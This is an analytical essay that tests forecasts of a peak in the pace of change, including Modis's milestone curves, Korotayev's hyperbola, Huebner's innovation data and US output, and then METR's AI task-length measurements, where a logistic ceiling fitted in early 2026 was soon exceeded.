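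Modis himself noticed such level stretches, in which milestones came at fairly regular intervals. They separated seven bursts of acceleration, from the formation of the galaxy to modern science. He drew an S-curve for each burst by eye because there were too few points for a proper fit. All the earlier level stretches ended in renewed acceleration. Modis expects a slowdown next, but the two similar intervals between milestones in the twentieth century are weak evidence for one.

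### Who chooses the events

Modis added his own list partly because Sagan was the only other author to cover the twentieth century, and Sagan's calendar was too coarse. A second of Sagan's year represents about 475 years, and from 4,800 years ago onward he lists roughly one entry per second, so the calendar's format determined the spacing of these entries. Modis had to fill the gap, and he printed all the lists so that others could check them. But on his measure, the milestones of 1900 and 1950 account for about three quarters of all the complexity added since the Big Bang, and he chose the dates that determine both waits.

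The other lists have biases too. Several are devoted to the ancestry of humans, which helps to explain why the first orangutans count as a milestone as important as the origin of life. Only Boyer's and Modis's lists directly answered the question of which 25 events mattered most. Modis argues that the other authors answered it implicitly by deciding what to include, but an author writing about fossil primates leaves out most of history regardless of its importance.

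Kurzweil says the trend does not depend on who selects the events, because it appears in fifteen lists. Two of the fifteen come from Modis's publications, and Modis based his list partly on twelve of the others. According to Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Modis answered Kurzweil by questioning whether the data were independent, an objection that also weakens Modis's own curve.

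Even fully independent lists could share a bias if people compiled them at about the same time. Sandberg points out that records are better for recent periods and that recent events may seem more dramatic. Someone who remembers one great event from the past fifty years, one from the fifty years before and one from the century before that will see acceleration in any era. This bias exaggerates acceleration, so it weakens Kurzweil's argument more than Modis's. Lists may also leave out some of the latest milestones, because an event's importance often takes decades to become clear. Lists from earlier centuries would provide a better test, since they would show whether change always seems fastest in the compiler's own time.

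Modis defends the human perspective by citing the physicist John Wheeler's view that the laws of physics depend on the existence of consciousness, and concludes that "the human point of view is all that counts". This position is reasonable for measuring how fast change feels, but it does not fit well with using the same curve to date the end of the universe.

A referee of the 2002 paper mentioned Richard Coren's list of 13 "critical transitions". Modis fitted a logistic curve to it and got a midpoint of about 1860. He called the agreement with the 1990 midpoint exceptionally good, though he thought it fortuitous. The difference of 130 years is tiny compared with the age of the universe, but it matters when asking whether change is peaking now. A midpoint of 1860 would mean that the pace of change began to fall before the telephone and the aeroplane were invented.

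### Unequal importance and different eras

Modis defends the assumption of equal importance with Pareto's rule, by which 20% of the events account for 80% of the effect. He argues that if he takes only the most important events, they will all be of comparable importance. But if the rule also applied within that top group, a fifth of its milestones would carry 80% of its importance, and each of them would on average be 16 times as important as each of the rest.

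Much smaller differences in importance are enough to remove the slowdown. Since importance is complexity multiplied by waiting time, a more important milestone should have a longer wait after it. The wait after 1950 was about 1.6 times as long as the exponential implies, so the exponential would fit if that milestone were 1.6 times as important as the average. This is easy to believe, because Modis's milestone for 1950 also includes the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik, and he says that the importance of events with the same date should be added together.

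Another objection is that one curve should not cover both the formation of galaxies and the invention of agriculture. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) finds that cosmic evolution slowed for a few billion years after the Big Bang, so the early universe seems to have followed a different pattern. The slowdown doesn't show in Modis's list because he counts the Big Bang and the formation of the first particles and atoms as one milestone.

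Modis replies that leaving out the first two milestones hardly changes the curves, and that even leaving out everything before humans would not change them much, because the data depart from an exponential only after the fall of Rome. Both points are probably correct, but they also mean that billions of years of cosmic and biological history provide almost no evidence for a peak, and that the case for one depends on the last five waits between milestones.

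### Waiting for the next milestone

In an update to his 2002 article, Modis noted that the exponential trend predicted three milestones would appear by 2018, but none had. The same trend predicted five by 2021. He takes their absence as support for the logistic curve, and he still describes the data with a logistic curve in Modis (2026).

Modis is right that the exponential forecast looks bad, since hardly anyone would name five events since 1995 that rank with the discovery of DNA's structure or the invention of writing. But he gives no rule for recognizing a milestone when it happens. He suggests that the one due in 2033 could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, along with a human mission to Mars. If a cluster spread over many years can count, its date is largely a matter of choice. He suggests teleportation or the creation of life for 2078.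 Boyer's list ends with two undated future milestones, the devastation of the environment and the disappearance of humans. Modis notes that some scientists might prefer those.

The failure of the exponential is also weak evidence about whether change will slow down. If milestones kept arriving every 45 years, the next two would come in 2040 and 2085, while the logistic curve predicts 2033 and 2078. The first wait predicted by the logistic curve is shorter than the last actual wait, so observers could not clearly distinguish a slowdown from a steady pace until well into the twenty-second century.

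### A hyperbola with a date in the late 2020s

Korotayev fitted a third curve to Modis's milestones. He plotted their frequency against the calendar, which Modis had thought impossible for an exponential or a logistic, and looked for the singular date that gave the best fit. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, he gives the result as

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003,

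where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that he treats the curve as a simple hyperbola. In practice, each wait uses up about half of the time left until 2029. Around the year 29, with 2,000 years left, milestones came about once every thousand years, and around 1829, with 200 years left, about once a century.

The curve explains 99.9% of the variation in the data, but the frequencies range over so many powers of ten that the equation could typically be off by about 20% and still reach that figure. The fit is good by other standards too. For the last five waits, the simple hyperbola gives 715, 277, 123, 63 and 38 years, which is closer overall to the actual waits than either of Modis's curves.

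Korotayev criticizes Kurzweil for calling the trend exponential when it is hyperbolic. A trend that is exponential by milestone number is hyperbolic by date, but the two descriptions differ when the data are irregular. Modis's exponential predicts each wait from the milestone's number, so an unusually long wait does not change the next prediction, as it would with a hyperbola, which predicts from the date. With dates on the horizontal axis, the last wait is only about 17% longer than expected, and most of the bend that Modis interpreted as a slowdown disappears.

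The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had independently compiled 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the end of the Soviet bloc. Korotayev reports that Panov and Modis did not know of each other's work and did not share a single source. Many of their events differ, especially between the first dinosaurs and modern humans. Yet Panov's list gives almost the same equation:

y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01.

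Korotayev had strong doubts about how both men chose and dated their events. He began to take the lists seriously only when he saw how similar the equations were. He also noticed that von Foerster's formula for world population becomes infinite in about 2027 as well.

The similar exponents are evidence that two people working separately saw the same overall pattern in history, though the biases towards recent events could produce that pattern in both lists. The similar dates are less surprising, because only the most recent events can determine the singular date. Moving it by ten years changes the expected wait after the fall of Rome by less than 1%. Both lists have a milestone in 1950 and another 41 to 45 years later, in the 1990s. If that wait is about half of the time remaining in 1950, the singular date must fall around the 2030s.

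Other methods and lists give different dates. Panov's own calculation put the singularity in 2004, and Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, arrived at 1981. Sandberg describes a formula by the astronomer Gerald Hawkins for great shifts in human thinking. The formula converges on 2053 but rests on only five data points.

The match with world population may be more than a coincidence. Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that the population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the waits shortened by a similar factor. Let n be the number of revolutions so far, N the population and α the factor by which it grows each time, so that N = kαⁿ, where k is a constant. If the population also follows the hyperbola N = K/(2027 − t), where K is another constant, then

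n = [log(K/k) − log(2027 − t)] / log α,

and the number of revolutions per year is

dn/dt = 1 / [(2027 − t) log α].

The pace of history then follows the same hyperbola as the population. The feedback between people and inventions could explain this for the human part of the list, but not for the billions of years before there were people, which the same curve also fits.

An infinite rate of change is impossible, so Korotayev takes the singular date in the late 2020s as a sign that acceleration must give way to slower change around then, and he does not expect an explosion of change. Population growth stopped following its hyperbolic curve decades before 2027, and he thinks the pace of history had also begun to slow well before the singular date.

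The first part of this argument is sound. Korotayev's equation for Modis's list gives about one milestone a year by the end of 2026 and would give one a month soon afterwards, so the curve has to fail. But it could fail without a slowdown, since change could level off at a high and steady pace or continue to accelerate more gently. The milestone lists cannot distinguish between these outcomes, and Korotayev relies on measurements of population, economic growth and technological progress for his view that a slowdown has already begun.

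## Whether the pace of change has peaked

Modis has said since 2002 that the pace of change is at or near its peak. He has updated the claim several times, so readers can see how his estimate responds to new data.

### A peak that moves

| Published | Latest milestone | Peak of change | Next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Internet, 1995 | about 1990 | 2038 |
| 2012 | Internet, 1995 | mid-1990s | 2033 |
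| 2022 | Internet, 1995 | about 1990 | 2033 |
| 2025 | AI, 2023 | about 2016 | 2050–2052 |
| 2026 | AI, 2023 | about 2015 | about 2050 |

The first three rows come from the same 28 milestones. While no new milestone appeared, Modis counted the absence as support for his curve. Then Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted AI as a 2023 milestone, ten years ahead of his forecast, and refitted the curve. The new list has 14 milestones and starts with the domestication of fire. The curve's midpoint is now at milestone 13.75, or 13.71 if only the major events count. The Internet is number 13 and AI is number 14, so these midpoints correspond to about 2016 and 2015.

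Modis writes that the arrival of AI seems to reinforce his conclusion. He has a point, because AI arrived 28 years after the Internet, which is closer to the logistic curve's prediction of 38 years than to the exponential's prediction of about 13. But AI still arrived ten years earlier than the logistic curve predicted, so change was faster than that curve implied. Modis measures the complexity that a milestone adds by the inverse of the wait for the next one, so by his measure the Internet added about a third more complexity than he had forecast.

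The old midpoint would be 12.89 on the new numbering, so adding one milestone moved the midpoint by almost one milestone. It also raised the fitted ceiling, which is the total complexity that will ever accumulate, by 34%. The peak moved about 25 years later, and the two papers were 23 years apart.

In Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemics, logistic fits generally put the ceiling at about twice the current level until the real midpoint arrived. Modis's latest ceiling is similar, at 1.95 times the complexity in his data so far. A real peak would look like this too, so the resemblance does not prove him wrong. But a fitted midpoint near the present is weak evidence of a peak, because the method tends to produce one whether or not the peak has arrived.

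The new list is not much more independent than the old one. Its 128 dates come mainly from Sagan, Boyer, a list that Modis made with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and Modis edited. Modis also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists saw the list and each suggested one or two additions. Modis says they "tacitly approved" the rest, but people who review a finished list are less likely to notice a missing event than people who make their own.

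Modis thinks it unlikely that he has overlooked a recent milestone, because people recognized the importance of most milestones at once. The transistor, which is on his list, is a counterexample. The New York Times reported it in 1948 in a few paragraphs at the end of a column of radio news. Social media is also a difficult case for his argument. In his 2012 chapter, Modis recalled a woman telling him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years. He now lists "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media" as his milestone for 2023.

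### The 2026 dates by hand

Modis's 2026 paper keeps the fit for the major events and lists their dates, so anyone can check the arithmetic. The first wait between milestones, from fire to spoken language, lasted 400,000 years. The last five lasted 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The waits shrank by a factor of about 14,000 in 12 steps, an average of 2.2 per step. If the wait after AI shrinks by the same factor, it will last 13 years, and the next milestone will come around 2036. The logistic curve gives a wait of 27 years and a date of 2050.

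The waits have shrunk more slowly since 1900 than the long-run average, so the data show some bend. A straight line fitted to all 13 waits on a logarithmic scale gives 13 years for the wait after the Internet, less than half the actual figure. But the wait after the invention of agriculture fell below the same line by about as much, and acceleration continued afterwards.

A bend can also mean that acceleration has weakened but not ended. The table compares Modis's logistic with a curve on which each wait is the previous one divided by 1.65.

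| Milestone | Actual wait (years) | Milder acceleration | Modis's logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing | 287 | 203 | 319 |
| Industrial revolution | 103 | 123 | 149 |
| Modern physics | 46 | 75 | 74 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 46 | 45 | 42 |
| Internet | 28 | 27 | 29 |
| AI | not yet known | 17 | 27 |

The milder acceleration matches the last four intervals between milestones slightly better than the logistic curve does, and it puts the next milestone in about 2040. It fits the earliest milestones poorly, but those hardly affect Modis's own fit.

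Modis reports that his curve fits the data with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. About three quarters of the variation in his complexity values comes from the last three waits, so the high R² is little evidence that the curve fits the rest of history. His midpoint lies beyond the last wait in the data, so every data point is on the rising side of the curve and the decline is entirely an extrapolation.

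Small changes to the older dates make little difference. The 2025 paper also gives average dates for clusters of events. With those dates, the last five waits are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. They remove the twentieth-century pause, when two waits in a row lasted 46 years, but only move the forecast from 2050 to 2052.

The date of the latest milestone matters far more. Modis says he dates a milestone from when society began to feel its effects. For a milestone that includes social media and big data, 2012 would be defensible, since Facebook reached a billion users that year and a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The wait after the Internet would then be 17 years. The wait before it was 2.7 times as long, so the recent waits would show no slowdown.

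### Entropy, coffee and a worn die

Modis also argues from physics that complexity has to rise and then fall. He defines entropy, S, as the information content of a system, and complexity, C, as its capacity to take in information at a given time. Entropy is then the accumulated total of complexity, or

C = dS/dt,

where t is time. If entropy climbs along an S-curve, complexity follows the bell-shaped life-cycle curve and peaks at the midpoint.

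Besides cream mixing into coffee, Modis illustrates this with a die that people throw for centuries. As its corners wear down, the die can also come to rest on a rounded corner, so its behaviour becomes harder to predict. Eventually it wears into a sphere, which lands the same way every time and is easy to describe. He takes the sphere to have maximum entropy and minimum complexity.

The die is a poor illustration of his formula. If all landings of the sphere count as the same, a throw carries no information, and its information-theoretic entropy is zero. If every orientation counts as a different outcome, the entropy is high, but a throw is harder to describe than before.

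Entropy does not have to follow an S-curve either. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never decreases, but the law doesn't determine how fast it grows. When a hot stone falls into cold water, entropy rises fastest at the start, when the difference in temperature is greatest. By Modis's formula, complexity would also be highest at the start and then fall.

The formula also doesn't match the quantity Modis measures, because it refers to growth per unit of time and his curve shows growth per milestone. If entropy is the sum of the complexity that milestones add, the Internet added 1/28 of a unit over 28 years. Entropy then grew by 1/784 of a unit per year, while Modis plots complexity as 1/28.

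Modis admits that the relationship "cannot be rigorously generalized in all cases", because it would give any system in equilibrium a complexity of zero. He also notes that the coffee simulation by Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette remains unpublished. He regards the argument as a source of qualitative insight. This is a reasonable use of an analogy, but an analogy cannot show that a decline must come.

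The larger difficulty is that society is an open system. In his 2022 paper, Modis states the formula for closed systems but describes the world of his milestones as open. To justify applying the formula there, he cites the physicist Walter Grandy, who argued that the rate of change of entropy governs large-scale processes in systems out of equilibrium. Grandy's argument would make that rate important but gives no reason to expect it to peak.

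LePoire writes in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* that a complex system out of equilibrium with its surroundings has to use energy to maintain itself, and that more complex systems seem to need a greater flow of energy. The Earth receives sunlight and radiates heat into space, which carries entropy away, and the sun has about five billion years of fuel left. The second law of thermodynamics therefore allows human societies either to become more complex for a very long time or to collapse next century.

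Open systems can still pass a peak. LePoire gives the example of an ecosystem that grows back after a fire and becomes more complex until some resource, such as water, runs short. He also cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who held that civilizations collapse when the burdens of additional complexity outweigh its benefits. Either mechanism could apply to modern society, and both are more plausible reasons for a decline than entropy. But a forecaster would have to measure the scarce resource or the growing burdens to estimate when the peak occurs, and Modis derives his date only from the milestones.

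### The population lag

Modis finds further support in world population. On his logistic fit, the number of people added each year peaked in 1997. He reports that the complexity curve lags the population curve by 23 to 25 years, which he notes is about the time a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing. He says the match does not prove causation.

The match depends heavily on the latest refit. With the 1990 midpoint from 2002, complexity would have peaked seven years before population growth did, but with a midpoint of 2016 it would have peaked 19 years after. Any two single-peaked curves will line up if one is shifted by the right amount, so a plausible lag between their peaks is weak evidence.

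If new adults drive innovation, births are a better measure than population growth, which subtracts deaths. An old person's death this year does not reduce the number of 25-year-olds a generation later. Annual births worldwide peaked in the early 2010s at more than 140 million. Adding 25 years would put the peak of complexity in the late 2030s. Adding the same 25 years to the peak in percentage population growth, which came in the 1960s, would put it around 1990.

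Modis also changes Robin Hanson's claim about shrinking populations to say that slower population growth means declining innovation 25 years later. But the United Nations expects the world's population to keep growing until the 2080s, so under Hanson's version the decline in innovation could still be most of a century away.

Most births also occur far from where innovation happens. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) find in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* that one or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's people accounted for half of its innovations over the past three centuries. Changes in education and research in those countries could easily outweigh a change in the world's birth rate.

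Modis similarly observes that the baby boomers' lives coincide with the peak of complexity. He counts everyone born from 1934 to 1972 as a boomer and assumes that they live for 80 years, so their lives span 1934 to 2052. Those 118 years would include almost any peak near the present.

### American output

Economic output is a more objective measure than a list of milestones, and Modis has used it too. His 2012 logistic curve for US output had almost reached its midpoint, and he forecast that growth would slow progressively from 2013. In *Long-term GDP forecasts and the prospects for growth*, Modis (2013) fitted another logistic curve to output per person and described it as well advanced.

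So far, US output does not show the slowdown expected on a logistic curve past its midpoint, where the amount added each year should shrink. In 2017 prices, annual output grew by roughly $500 billion a year between 2013 and 2024. It had grown by roughly $300 billion a year in the previous decade, which included the financial crisis, and by about $470 billion a year in the decade before that. Percentage growth between 2013 and 2024 averaged about 2.4% a year, also higher than in the previous decade, though lower than in the second half of the twentieth century.

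Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, report that studies generally project that growth in world output per person will continue to slow in the coming decades. The percentage growth rate can fall for a long time while each year still adds more output than the last, so these projections do not imply that output is near a ceiling.

### Innovations per person

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, put the peak much earlier than Modis did. He took 7,198 events since the Middle Ages from a published history of science and technology, divided the number per year by the world's population, and found that innovation per person peaked in 1873. He estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

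He fitted the rate with a bell curve adjusted for population:

r = 15.11 P^0.3078 exp(−0.00001732 [P^0.3078 (t − 1832)]²).

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is the population in billions, and t is the year. Multiplying r by P gives the number of events per year worldwide.

| | 1873 | 1950 | 1980 | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events per billion people | 16 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
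| Events worldwide | 21 | 33 | 41 | 36 | 23 |

Under Huebner's equation, the world's total rate of innovation kept rising until about 1980, more than a century after the rate per person peaked. People experience the total rate, because an invention affects everyone who uses it, regardless of how many people invented nothing. His data are therefore a better measure of the average person's inventiveness than of the pace of change.

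Modis (2005) replied to Huebner in *Discussion of Huebner Article* that innovators make up a declining share of the world's population. If most population growth happens where few people have the means to do research, innovation per person can fall even though researchers are as productive as ever. Huebner had anticipated this objection and also counted US patents per American, which peaked in 1916. But Reason (2005) noted that the patent rate had halved by 1985 and then recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999. By 2019 it had passed the old peak, with Americans receiving about 500 US patents per million people, compared with fewer than 400 in 1916. Changes in patent law contributed to the rise, but a forecaster who took the earlier decline as a sign of an approaching limit would have been wrong.

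Huebner thought his estimate was conservative because recent events are more often mere improvements. For example, his source lists 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions. Vice's *Fundamental Innovation Peaked in 1870 and That's a Good Thing* describes a study by Youn and colleagues, who found that about 40% of new patents refine older ones, a share that has stayed roughly constant for a long time. They argue that inventors always build new technologies from existing components, so refinement is not a sign of exhaustion.

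The choice of book does not seem to explain Huebner's result. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that a researcher named Woodley compared Huebner's index with others and found a correlation of 0.865 with one based on Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. The lists could still share a bias if their compilers had similar ideas about what counts as important.

Buera and colleagues reached a different result with a much larger list of 54,079 innovations, which they extracted from Wikipedia using AI language models. They found that innovations per person had risen enormously over the very long run. In the United States the rate rose steadily for two centuries, with no peak in 1916. The rate stagnated in Britain after the first industrial revolution and in Germany after the 1930s, yet both countries kept getting richer, partly by adopting inventions from elsewhere.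 Innovation can therefore peak in one country while it continues to accelerate worldwide.

Wikipedia's editors may know recent inventions better than old ones, so this list may exaggerate the rise. Buera and colleagues stop at 1999 because newer innovations may not be fully recorded yet, so their data cannot show whether the pace peaked in 2016.

### Research effort and AI

Stronger evidence for a coming slowdown is that sustaining progress takes more and more researchers. In a 2020 article in the American Economic Review, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, they found that research productivity, the growth each researcher produces, halved about every 13 years.

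To keep progress steady, the number of researchers would have to double every 13 years. The number of human researchers cannot keep doubling forever, especially once the population stops growing. Unlike the milestone curve, this argument gives a clear reason for a slowdown, but it depends on research still being done only by people.

Individual fields can pass a peak. LePoire found that discoveries in fundamental physics followed a logistic curve and came fastest in the early to middle twentieth century. Computing then advanced rapidly while physics slowed, so one field's decline is a poor guide to the overall pace of change.

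Huebner himself listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again. Its effect probably differs between fields, because a computer can check a mathematical proof quickly, whereas a drug trial takes years and a new power plant often takes longer. Even in AI research, Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress as of October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

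### What would refute the claim by 2036

On Modis's latest curve, the wait between milestones never falls below about 27 years. A new milestone by 2036 would mean a wait of 13 years at most, which would refute the curve. Even a milestone in the early 2040s would be early by a larger fraction of the predicted wait than AI was. Modis could fit another curve with a later midpoint, but that would be a new forecast.

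The test needs a rule for what counts as a new milestone, and forecasters should agree on it beforehand. Modis expects the next milestone to combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. In 2022 he expected bioengineering and nanotechnology to arrive together with AI in 2033. If AI systems help cure most cancers in 2032, he could count the cure as a new milestone or as part of the AI milestone of 2023. One workable rule would be to ask several panels in 2036 to list the greatest breaks in history since 1900, without telling them about the forecasts. Forecasters would count a new milestone if most panels listed an event after 2023 that was more than wider use of existing AI.

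If no milestone appears by 2036, the long-run shrinkage of the wait between milestones by a factor of 2.2 will look doubtful, but that alone will not show that a decline has begun. If the wait stays at 28 years, the next two milestones will come in 2051 and 2079. The logistic curve puts them in 2050 and 2085, so the milestones cannot distinguish a decline from a steady pace until about 2080.

Yearly output statistics allow an earlier test. If real US output grows by an average of more than $500 billion a year between 2026 and 2036, Modis's forecast of a slowdown from 2013 will have failed for a second decade.

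## AI systems' task lengths: a ceiling fitted in early 2026

A ceiling fitted in February 2026 to the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete failed within months. Task length has no natural maximum. AI systems improve so quickly that a fitted ceiling can fail this soon, whereas forecasts about American output or the next great milestone take decades to check.

### How METR measures time horizons

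METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, times skilled people on software tasks and gives AI systems the same tasks. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

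METR then fits a curve to each system's successes and failures:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. If β is 1, the odds of success are h/t, so a system with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. This curve is logistic, but it describes one system at one date, so it does not imply that horizons will level off over time.

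A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A system with that horizon may not be able to do every two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer, unfamiliar with the project, could do in that time, and most real work is messier and harder to score.

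In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. The best horizon was then about one hour. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 7.4 more doublings, or a little over four years at that pace.

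### A logistic curve for 15 models

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, so by this fit growth had already begun to slow. METR had also tried a logistic curve in its 2025 paper, but put the midpoint far in the future.

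The midpoint gives a rough value for the ceiling. METR had measured a horizon of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes at the midpoint, 6 June. The ceiling is twice that, or about three and a half hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, would already have reached more than 80% of it.

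The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so it typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. But Ge and colleagues judged the curves on the same 15 points they had used for fitting, and the logistic has one more adjustable constant. They also minimized errors in minutes, while METR had fitted logarithms, so the latest models largely determined their result. If a logistic curve with this midpoint and ceiling comes close to the 2025 models, it gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of well under a minute, but METR had measured about five minutes.

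The evidence for a bend in 2025 was weak. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models that year. The 95% interval was 48 to 165 minutes for o3 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the measurements could not show whether growth had sped up or slowed down between those two models.

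METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. Jonas Moss argued in a LessWrong post the same month that METR's data cannot distinguish between different trajectories. Both objections also limit confidence in a long exponential forecast, which is close to the point Ge and colleagues wanted to make. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to highlight how fragile existing forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

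### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Their second model gives a reason for a plateau. It divides a system's ability into two parts. The first is its base ability, which comes mainly from more training data and larger models. The second is reasoning, which companies add by training a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first major model of this kind. The two parts multiply:

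h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r),

where b is base ability, r is reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For a model without reasoning, r is zero. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time.

The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability levelled off because it became too expensive to keep enlarging the models, and reasoning then kept overall growth going. The reasoning midpoint was four months after the paper appeared, so the predicted slowdown in reasoning was an extrapolation. Only about seven of the 15 models had reasoning.

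Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about what happens when any number of logistic curves multiply each other. They take k curves with evenly spaced midpoints:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα).

Here x is time, α is the spacing, which must be at least 2, and σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Before the first midpoint, f grows like e^(kx). After the last midpoint, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

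The growth rates of multiplied quantities add up, which explains the result. Suppose three curves with widely spaced midpoints each grow at first by 10% a year. Their product looks exponential over short periods, but its growth rate falls from about 30% a year to about 20% when the first curve levels off, then to about 10%, and finally to almost zero.

The theorem proves that growth ends if the list of components ends, but it can't show that reasoning is the last component. Ge and colleagues accept this and say that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come, which they leave to people who know the field. Kurzweil and Modis disagree about much the same question for computing, where new technologies replace old ones instead of multiplying them.

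In the theorem, the percentage growth rate can only fall, but in METR's data it rises after 2023. The fitted model can reproduce such a rise because its reasoning factor, 1 + γ₂r, starts at 1 and adds no growth until reasoning improves.

### The ceiling fails

Before the paper appeared, METR had published a measurement above its ceiling of three and a half hours. On 19 December 2025, METR reported a horizon of 289 minutes, almost five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this measurement alone could not refute the ceiling.

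In January 2026 METR revised its tasks, increasing the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). The table uses the new tasks throughout. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and those for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview come from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

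| Model | Date | Horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.06 | 0.03–0.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8–12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 5.3–66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 | 8.5–55 |

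The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, so the old ceiling of three and a half hours isn't directly comparable with these figures. But a logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint, whatever the units. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted midpoint, and within eight months Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon at least 4.5 times as long. Even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval is 2.4 times GPT-5's estimate.

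Analysing the data differently would still leave the ceiling too low. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Even a 35% reduction would leave Mythos Preview's horizon above ten hours.

The seven-month exponential was also wrong. Starting from Opus 4.5, it gives about 8 hours in March 2026, half of what METR measured. The two-part model of Ge and colleagues closely followed METR's exponential until July 2026, so it was too low even before its plateau began. Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By early March she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

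METR's doubling times, in days, are shorter for more recent periods:

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

For models released before 2023, METR kept the old estimates in both columns. The columns use somewhat different sets of models, but METR attributes most of the difference in results to the change in tasks. That change lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for newer models, which made recent progress look faster. Growth accelerated on both sets of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move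 them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Time horizons may still have a ceiling, even though this one failed. The interval for Mythos Preview is so wide that the model could be at the midpoint of a curve with a ceiling of 32 hours or near the start of one with a ceiling of 10,000 hours. The failure also doesn't show that exponential growth will continue. An exponential forecast did better mainly because it had no ceiling to exceed, and its growth rate was still wrong.

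### How a test can create a ceiling

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a system answers correctly, which can't exceed 100%. Suppose a system's horizon doubles steadily and a benchmark consists entirely of 30-hour tasks. With odds of success equal to h/t, the scores are:

| Time horizon (hours) | 7.5 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |

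The score follows a logistic curve exactly, although the horizon grows exponentially. An analyst who saw only the scores would correctly find a midpoint at 50% and a ceiling at 100%, but would be wrong to conclude that AI progress was slowing, because the ceiling is a property of the test.

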